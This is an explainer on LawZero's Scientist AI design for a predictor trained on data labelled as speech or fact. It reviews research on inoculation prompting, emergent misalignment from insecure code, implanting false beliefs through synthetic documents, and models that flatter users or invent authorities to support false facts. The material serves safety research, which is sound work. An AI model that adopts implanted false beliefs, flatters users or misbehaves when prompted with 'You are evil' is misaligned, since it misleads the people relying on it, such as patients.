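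Another method, inoculation prompting, gives the model an instruction that accounts for bad behaviour in its training data. When developers fine-tune a model on insecure code, it can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on such code preceded by the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" did not show emergent misalignment when they were later given no instruction or asked to be helpful, honest and harmless.

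A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested the idea with harmless traits. The researchers used half of 3,372 instructions to train a model to give playful, brief responses, and kept the other half for evaluation. When the training instructions asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it would have without that request, but hardly any briefer. The more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the less of that trait the model acquired, and a very strong instruction could leave the model with less of the trait than it had at the start.

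This is probably because an instruction to be brief already accounts for the short answers, so training puts little pressure on the model to be brief in general. LawZero hopes for the same effect from recording that the manufacturer of C was speaking, since the label would explain the praise without the model becoming a promoter itself. But the playful model suggests that a label may protect a model only from behaviour the label leads it to expect. "A company press release said" would account for ordinary promotion, but perhaps not for a carefully disguised lie.

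### When the label warns that a document is false

Inoculation concerns how a model behaves. For questions about C, a label also has to stop the model from believing false claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on this in *Believe It or Not*. They tried to make language models believe 24 false facts. For each one, they had another model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

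The model often treated the false fact as real knowledge. It used the fact in related tasks and usually maintained it when a second model argued against it. The method worked better for plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, than for what the researchers called egregious ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

In one variation, the researchers changed whether the documents named well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. This made no difference to the model's belief. In another, they added disclaimers that the documents were false, which weakened belief only in the egregious facts.

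That is a strong reason to doubt any plan that relies on labels alone, because a false claim that C lowers blood pressure would be one of the plausible ones. Yet Krasheninnikov's model did learn to use its tags. One difference is that those tags predicted which documents would help with later questions, whereas nothing in Slocum and colleagues' training rewarded the model for heeding a disclaimer. The model still had to predict the words of a document that presented the falsehood as true, which is easier if the model represents it as true despite the disclaimer.

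LawZero's training objective would instead have the model estimate the probability of "x is true" as one explanation of each document, and the Explainer could generate "somebody invented this" as another. A disclaimer would then be evidence for the second explanation. This might be enough to avoid the problem, but only an experiment can show whether it is.

There is also reason to expect that claims labelled as speech will have some influence on the model's factual answers. LawZero wants the words "lowers blood pressure" to mean the same thing in a press release as in factual syntax, because the model would learn their meaning partly from press releases. The two kinds of statement would therefore share much of the network. Forty thousand reports that C works could strengthen the association between C and lower blood pressure wherever those words appear, including in answers to factual questions.

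Ordinary models are already inconsistent in how they treat hearsay. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a study in which models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals and social media, until the less credible source repeated its claim several times. Turkish has a natural version of contextualization, because a verb's ending can show whether the speaker witnessed an event or only heard about it. In a test that used these endings, people gave more weight to credible sources, but the effect in language models was unstable and often reversed. People are also inconsistent, because they discount a claim from an untrustworthy source less as time passes.

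Sutradhar and Roger (2026) ran a more encouraging experiment in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They tried to train a single model to believe any fact they placed in a special tag. They generated about ten thousand false facts, with 200 to 500 documents for each, and put the relevant fact in the tag before every document. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these pairs and then gave it new false facts. The table shows how often the model answered simple questions as if a new fact were true, without mentioning the tag.

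| Number of facts in training | Share of answers that acted on the new fact |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

The model had learned a general rule that connects a label to what follows it. It also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, whereas models trained on a single unlabelled false fact lost that ability. This supports the idea that a label can limit the effects of false text, but the label did not do this alone. The researchers also trained the model on true facts and on ordinary questions without a label, partly to keep its normal answers unchanged.

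The tag presented each fact as true, which makes it closer to LawZero's factual syntax than to a communication act. The experiment therefore doesn't show that "the manufacturer claimed" would produce the right amount of doubt. But it does show how damaging a wrong factual label could be, because in some answers the model invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated.

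### Errors in the labelling

Nobody could relabel the web by hand, so the contextualizing program would probably be a language model, with whatever flattery and bias it had picked up in its own training.

Suppose 100 web pages falsely claim that C works, and the program misfiles 1% of claims as factual observations. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the pages enters the data as a fact is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. A single misfiled page would be enough to make the Predictor accept that C works, because it treats factual observations as certain. A systematic error would be worse. If the program accepted anything that looked like a journal article as a report of measurements, it would misfile every journal article ghostwritten for the manufacturer.

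*Hearsay or Fact?* cites a large 2026 test in which current models performed close to chance at recognising reliable sources. They relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

Telling a model how reliable a source is may not help much either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an experiment with four-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The prompt gave another predictor's answer and stated how often that predictor was right. A predictor that was right 25% of the time did no better than chance, so its answer should have changed nothing. If the predictor was right 0% of the time, the models should have ruled its answer out. Both models tested, one from the Gemma family and one from Qwen, moved substantially towards the predictor's answer in both cases. They also moved further towards the answer of a predictor right 1% of the time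 than towards that of one right 5% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues give the program an easier task than these tests do. The program classifies each record by type and treats doubtful cases as communication acts. The Predictor then estimates how reliable each source is.

This is a good reply to the worry about judging sources, but someone still has to choose which scientific statements to treat as facts. The program must also put each claim into words, and if it shortens "C lowered blood pressure in six of our ten patients" to "C lowers blood pressure", the Predictor cannot recover the missing detail. A program trained to please readers might make many such changes in the same direction.

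One precaution, which LawZero does not propose, would be to treat the program as another source. The data would record that the program classified a statement as a measurement, and the Predictor would estimate how often such classifications are right. But the Predictor would then have fewer facts to treat as certain, and it uses those facts to work out which other sources are reliable.

### Starting from an existing model

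LawZero intends to train the real Predictor from random initial values. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that this is safe because a random network has no coherent goals. Pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices, and such a network is very unlikely to make them by chance.

Another reason comes from Tice and colleagues, who found that the effects of pretraining text persisted through post-training in their models. Contextualized data might therefore not remove habits that an existing model had already learned. This also limits what we can learn from the experiments on disclaimers and inoculation, because the researchers started with trained models. A Predictor that had never learned to continue press releases might respond differently to a disclaimer.

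Fine-tuning an existing model could still be a useful test if the researchers trained two copies on the same text, one with contextualized records and one with the original pages. They would then ask each copy whether C works, with and without a remark that the patient believes it does. The patient's belief is weak evidence, so it should change the answer only slightly. If the remark had less effect on the copy trained on contextualized records, the labels would probably be the reason. If both copies still flattered the patient, the researchers could not tell whether the labels had failed or whether flattery learned before fine-tuning had persisted.

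Existing models could still influence a model trained from random initial values, because a language model might do the labelling and chatbots now write some of the text on the web. When someone posts a chatbot's flattering answer about C, flattery that began with human approval becomes text for the next model to imitate. Contextualization can deal with this if the record lists the chatbot as the source, but many such posts carry only a person's name.

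### The ability to imitate people remains

Even if the method works as intended, the Predictor will still have learned how to flatter and deceive. Bengio and colleagues make this explicit in Claim 4.9, where they argue that a good Predictor could in principle recover the next-word probabilities of an ordinary language model.

A short program could choose a word according to these probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. The program would amount to an ordinary language model and could write the next press release about C for the manufacturer. Bengio and colleagues include this claim to show that their system would be no less capable than today's models, and they present it as something an implementation must achieve.

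The Predictor also needs knowledge of deceit to make accurate predictions. It can discount the manufacturer's praise for C only if it can predict that the manufacturer would praise C whether or not the drug worked. Without any such knowledge, false statements would easily mislead it.

Knowledge of this kind can be easy to bring out. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that the models trained on insecure code behaved well by default but misbehaved again when prompted with "You are evil". Prompts that only mentioned code, even "You write secure code", also had some effect. Those models generate text, whereas the Predictor only assigns probabilities to statements, so a user would have to ask it about somebody's speech, or build a program like the one above, to get flattery out of it.

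Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore restrict public access. Users could ask questions only in factual syntax and could not ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A second copy of the system would filter out forbidden questions and those likely to lead to serious harm.

These restrictions would block the simplest ways to turn the Predictor into an imitator, but they would also block some valuable questions, such as whether the manufacturer of C would hide a failed trial. LawZero could not work under them, because a system that monitors AI agents has to predict what those agents will do. The people who run that system would need the unrestricted version.

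Most patients would also want a conversation rather than a bare probability, so another program would have to turn 0.33 into words. Bengio and colleagues allow an untrusted model to do this kind of work, with the Predictor checking its outputs for harm. If developers trained that model on human approval, it could tell a patient that many people feel better on C. That might be true, and harmless enough to pass the check, but still mislead the patient about whether C lowers blood pressure.

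## What a natural-language question means to the model

Wording can also mislead a patient before the Predictor produces a number. Someone has to turn the patient's question about compound C into a statement the system accepts, and the answer helps only if that statement means the same to the Predictor as to the patient.

### From a question to a probability

A query pairs a statement in factual syntax with an optional context, and the Predictor returns the probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's example, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the probability is 0.05. An ordinary language model's probability for that sentence would measure only how likely the words are to appear in a text.

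Suppose the university laboratory's favourable report is the only evidence about C, so the posterior probability of "compound C lowers blood pressure" is 0.79. (The figures for C in this section are again invented.) The statement "a cardiologist would say that compound C lowers blood pressure" has a different probability, because cardiologists who have read the same report must also decide whether it is strong enough to repeat. If 60% of them make such claims once they are 75% sure, and the rest wait until they are 95% sure, the probability that a randomly chosen cardiologist would say that C lowers blood pressure is 0.60.

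Both answers are right. The probability of 0.79 concerns the drug's effect on patients, while the 0.60 also depends on how cautious cardiologists are. If a regulator banned doctors from promoting unlicensed drugs, the probability that a cardiologist would praise C might fall almost to zero, but C would be just as likely to work.

A user can also put a cardiologist's opinion in the context. The Predictor would then treat it as true that the cardiologist said this, and estimate how likely C is to work given that statement. Putting "compound C lowers blood pressure" itself in the context would be a mistake, because the Predictor treats the context as true and should return a probability of 1. LawZero expects that a user could not sway the system just by writing "I believe", but that depends on the program that prepares the query. If it entered a patient's belief as a fact, the Predictor would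 assign that belief a probability of 1.

The Predictor also keeps no memory of earlier queries, so a patient who has explained that "C" means 50 milligrams a day would have to include that explanation in the context of every later query.

### Questions that miss their target

"Compound C lowers blood pressure" leaves out the dose, the patients, the length of treatment and the comparison. A fuller version would be "adults with high blood pressure who take 50 milligrams of C daily for 12 weeks will have lower average readings than similar adults who take a placebo". Different details would give a different statement, and C might work at one dose but not at another. The example about rain in Montreal names a place and a date for the same reason.

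The word "lowers" is also vague about how large the fall must be. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.79 to any fall, 0.60 to a fall of at least 2 millimetres of mercury (the usual unit of blood pressure), and 0.30 to a fall of at least 5. If it assigns equal probability to these three interpretations, its overall answer is their average, 0.56.

Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to have "semantic coverage", which roughly means that it does not confidently rule out the meaning the user intended unless the data justify doing so. Any remaining ambiguity should make the answer less certain.

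This protects users from a confident answer to the wrong question, but it also hides where the uncertainty comes from. An answer of 0.56 could mean that the evidence about C is weak or that the question was unclear. If a question had two equally likely readings, and the Predictor assigned a probability of 1 to one and 0 to the other, it would answer 0.50. The Explainer could list the readings for the user with a probability for each.

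Averaging is more useful when the Predictor acts as a guardrail. Designers would describe in ordinary words the harm they want to prevent, and the Predictor could average over several interpretations of that description. If there is a 20% chance that "harm" includes fainting, and a 50% chance that a patient will faint, that interpretation alone adds 10 percentage points to the estimated probability of harm. The system would be more cautious than if it had used only a narrower meaning.

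Some questions rest on a false assumption. "The trial that proved C works was blinded" presupposes that a trial proved C works. Philosophers disagree about whether the sentence is false or has no truth value when there was no such trial, but the Predictor's language allows only true and false. Suppose the Predictor gives the sentence a probability of 0.02, and therefore its negation 0.98. A user who saw only the 0.98 might conclude that an unblinded trial had proved that C works.

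It is safer to first ask whether any trial found an effect, then add the existence of such a trial to the context and ask whether it was blinded. The second answer assumes that the trial exists, so the Predictor would give it even if it assigned such a trial a very low probability. If the data ruled out such a trial completely, the context would have probability zero and the conditional probability would be undefined.

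A context can also fail to distinguish an observation from an action. Given that a patient takes C, the Predictor should estimate what happens to the sort of people who take C, who may also exercise more. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe C needs to know what would happen if this patient took it because of the prescription. Researchers who study causation write the doctor's case as "do(the patient takes C)".

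Bengio and colleagues use this notation for the Predictor's own answers, because publishing a forecast can change what happens. Suppose a newspaper asks whether most doctors will prescribe C next year, and publishing a probability q would change the true probability to 0.3 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 0.6 would still be correct once printed, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Other questions may have several such answers or none, so the scaffold, which decides what to release, would have to choose one or find the closest approximation.

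### Greetings, tastes and moral claims

Contextualization adds a speaker to "Hello!" and "Red is the best color", but Bengio and colleagues rewrite the remark about red in two ways. In one example, the new statement is that Yoshua prefers red, and in another, it is that he said red is the best color. People sometimes praise things out of politeness, so only the second statement is safe to record as an observation. The first is a hypothesis that might explain the remark.

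Moral claims are harder. Some philosophers think that "it is wrong to hide failed trials" is true or false in the same way as a claim about blood pressure. Non-cognitivists think that it expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. To the objection that contextualization has to take a side, Bengio and colleagues reply that "A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false on anyone's view, so the data can record it without settling the dispute. They add that their argument for accuracy covers only claims with a determinate truth value, and that even if moral claims have truth values, the Scientist AI is not guaranteed to find the right ones.

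This is a good answer for the records, but it does not fully cover the latent variables, because the Explainer must also consider whether each claim is true. Suppose a doctor writes that hiding failed trials is wrong. The builders have to either side with the non-cognitivists or disagree with them. They disagree if the Explainer treats "hiding failed trials is wrong" as a true-or-false variable, and they side with them if the contextualizing program classifies the remark as something other than a claim about the world.

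Users can often avoid the dispute by asking a more specific question, such as whether hiding the trials broke a particular law or whether most patients would object to it. LawZero expects the Predictor to be able to estimate whether an action violates a stated moral principle, which doesn't require judging whether the principle is correct.

### Asking about the probability itself

Bengio's suggestion to ask about the posterior applies to uncertain events as well as to C. In his 2025 talk, for example, he replaced "harm will occur" with "the probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95".

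This gives the user two probabilities with different meanings. The Predictor might give 0.79 to "C lowers blood pressure" and 0.97 to "the posterior probability that C lowers blood pressure is between 0.75 and 0.85". The first is below 1 because the records contain limited evidence about C, and the second because the Predictor may have miscalculated. With more computing power and the same records, the 0.97 should move towards 1 or 0, while the 0.79 should change only to correct an error.

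The user can also draw a conclusion about the interval from the ordinary answer. Let Q be the Predictor's answer, P<sub>n</sub> the posterior, and δ the largest likely gap between them. For an interval from l to h:

If l + δ < Q < h − δ, then l < P<sub>n</sub> < h

The interval therefore has to be wider than 2δ. If the Predictor's answers can be off by 0.03, no answer could confirm Bengio's interval from 0.9 to 0.95, because the answer would have to be both above 0.93 and below 0.92. Answers between 0.88 and 0.92 would confirm an interval from 0.85 to 0.95.

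Bengio and colleagues point out that the method also applies to things nobody can observe, such as intentions. We may never learn whether C's manufacturer meant to mislead doctors, but it is a mathematical question whether the posterior probability of this is below 0.2. However, the interval doesn't determine what the sentence means, so if the Predictor assigns the wrong meaning to "meant to mislead", a correct interval will contain the probability of a different claim.

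### What ties a latent variable to its words

Bengio and colleagues use the term "semantic anchoring" for the links that should make the variable named "C lowers blood pressure" mean what those words mean. The variable is linked to blood pressure readings, claims by different authors, paraphrases, translations, and statements that it implies or contradicts. As in the compression argument, a variable with the wrong meaning should fit some of this evidence badly. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the same idea as anchoring meaning by reusing words in many contexts.

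For example, the variable might come to mean "doctors prescribe C for high blood pressure". That is true of most drugs that lower blood pressure, so the change would be hard to notice in ordinary text. But some drugs lower blood pressure as a side effect of treating something else, and some that doctors prescribed for high blood pressure turned out not to work. If the data include patients' blood pressure readings for these drugs, the variable with the wrong meaning will predict those readings badly.

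Anchoring should therefore work well for "lowers blood pressure", which has many links to measurements, but less well for "the manufacturer meant to mislead doctors", where nearly all the evidence is what people wrote and did.

Bengio's worry that a latent variable's meaning might drift applies when these links are too weak. The July 2026 paper acknowledges that skill with language does not guarantee that a variable refers to the right thing. It says that when anchoring is weak, the Predictor should be uncertain or the system should decline to answer. This is sensible but works only if something reveals the weakness. For example, a variable that had come to mean "doctors prescribe C" might fit nearly all the available records, and the Predictor could be very confident about it.

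Bengio and colleagues extend their argument about coordinated errors to drift, but their safety theorem does not cover harm from honest, isolated mistakes, such as a patient taking a useless drug because of one misunderstood phrase.

### When the model's concepts are not ours

In drift, the model has the right concept but attaches the words to a different one. The model might instead have no concept that matches the words. Friedl and colleagues set aside this ontology mismatch, but ARC considers translating between human concepts and the model's to be the core difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

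Christiano and colleagues describe several ways a system's concepts might not match ours. It might model the world in terms of atoms, or it might use broader concepts than ours, for instance by predicting social trends from principles that never mention any individual's beliefs. A system of the second kind could forecast C's sales accurately, but its concepts would still need some translation before it could answer a question about what one doctor believes.

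They were most worried about messy mismatches, in which the system's concepts are neither more detailed nor broader than ours and may have no short explanation. In 2021, they thought large language models might use such concepts in at least some of their reasoning. They were unsure whether matching the system's concepts to ours made up 50% or 5% of the remaining problem.

In medicine, for example, a better model might divide high blood pressure, which doctors regard as one condition, into several conditions with different causes. C might help some of these and worsen others. The question "Does C treat high blood pressure?" would then have no simple counterpart in the model. The most useful reply would explain the division, which a single probability cannot do.

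In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth raises a similar difficulty about human values. People care about things they can only infer. For example, they want a stranger to be happy, not just to look happy. An AI system that tried to learn people's preferences by showing them pictures of possible worlds might conclude that they only want mass killings kept out of the news. To do better, it has to know what in the world corresponds to the variables in people's heads.

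Sometimes nothing in the model corresponds to what a question asks about. A person can care about the happiness of ghosts, but could ask the Predictor about it only by treating the false assumption that ghosts exist as true. Similarly, a patient might ask whether C restores the balance of the four humours, the bodily fluids of ancient medicine. Wentworth contrasts ghosts with trees. Studying one tree reveals something about others, so even an alien that thinks very differently from us could notice the pattern and find it useful.

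Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned this contrast into a theorem. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them using different latent variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, one set of observations tells you nothing more about the other.
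- **Redundancy:** you can work out the variable from either set alone.

The temperature of a gas in thermal equilibrium is an example. You can determine it from any large portion of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the details of one portion doesn't help you predict those of a distant one.

Bob's variables must also satisfy mediation but are otherwise unrestricted. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of working out her variable from Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. If it is, both sets of observations carry the same information about it, and Bob's variables must contain that information because they account for everything that connects the two sets. Conversely, Bob could use either set of observations as his variable, so Alice can be sure of working hers out only if each set alone determines it. The result holds approximately when the conditions are nearly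 met.

C's average effect could be close to a natural latent in a very large trial. Either half of the patients would give an accurate estimate of the effect, and if the effect is the only thing connecting the two halves, someone who knows it can learn nothing more about one half from the other. Any system that predicts the readings equally well, and whose variables account for that connection, must then contain the effect in some form, however strange its other concepts are. This is a strong reply to the worry about mismatched concepts, at least for things that people can measure repeatedly.

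The theorem is less reassuring about testimony. If every author repeats a common opinion about a drug, that opinion connects two large collections of their reports, and either collection reveals it. The theorem would then guarantee a translation of the opinion, but not of the drug's effect. It also shows only that a translation exists, not how to find it. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) criticizes research on natural latents for having too few worked examples and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics.

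Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that concepts tend to converge in practice: babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers find concepts they recognise inside neural networks. But a model can appear to share a concept without doing so. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that tests designed for people are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. Someone who answers ten varied questions about blood pressure correctly almost certainly knows what it is, but a model might answer the same ten correctly and then make a mistake that no such person would.

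### Testing whether the meaning holds

Bengio and colleagues propose testing the Predictor with sets of related statements. Some are minimal pairs, which differ in only one respect, such as whether a claim is stated in factual syntax or reported as something a person said. The table shows what the tests might look like for C if the Predictor gives "C lowers blood pressure" a probability of 0.79.

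| Test | Related statement | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "C reduces blood pressure" | 0.79 |
| Translation | "C fait baisser la tension artérielle" | 0.79 |
| Contradiction | "C does not lower blood pressure" | 0.21 |
| Entailment | "C affects blood pressure" | At least 0.79 |
| Minimal pair | "The laboratory reported that C lowers blood pressure" | 1, because the report is in the data |

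They also suggest testing factual syntax on subjects where the training data consist mostly of what people said.

A failure would be informative even if nobody knew whether C worked. If the Predictor gave 0.79 in English and 0.60 in French, and the translation was exact, at least one answer would be wrong by 0.095 or more. Passing is weaker evidence. A Predictor that gave 0.5 to every statement would pass every test in the table except the minimal pair. One that treated "lowers blood pressure" as meaning "doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure" might pass them all if it did so in both languages. Catching that mistake would require questions about drugs for which the two meanings give different answers.

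Bengio and colleagues do not report results from these tests, and the evidence from ordinary language models is mixed. Paraphrasing barely changed average scores on TruthfulQA, although individual answers could have changed without affecting the average. GPT-4o-mini's success at picking out book authors depended heavily on the prompt's wording. *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method* (2025) reports a milder effect in a small study, where a model's descriptions of music genres were consistent overall but shifted with the wording of the request.

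The evidence on translation is only indirect. *Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested language models on a board game in which players guess a word from clues. People succeeded more than 90% of the time, and no model succeeded more than 40% of the time. The models did worse in Dutch, French and Spanish than in English. They had particular trouble working out what other players intended and revising their early guesses, so they might have done worse in the other three languages because they reason less well in them, not because the words mean something different to them. A translation test for the Predictor would have to distinguish these two explanations.

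*Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) comes closest to comparing factual syntax with speech. It examined a model's internal activity on 20 prompts that began with "Fact:" and 20 that began with "I believe" followed by a common myth. For all 20 myths, the activity favoured words of hesitation over refutation. This could mean that the model was treating a user's belief differently from a fact, but the paper calls its first readings provisional. The two sets of prompts also called for different kinds of answer, since the factual ones needed a name, such as a country's currency, and the others needed a verdict. A proper minimal pair would keep the question the same and change only whether the claim was presented as a fact or as a person's belief.
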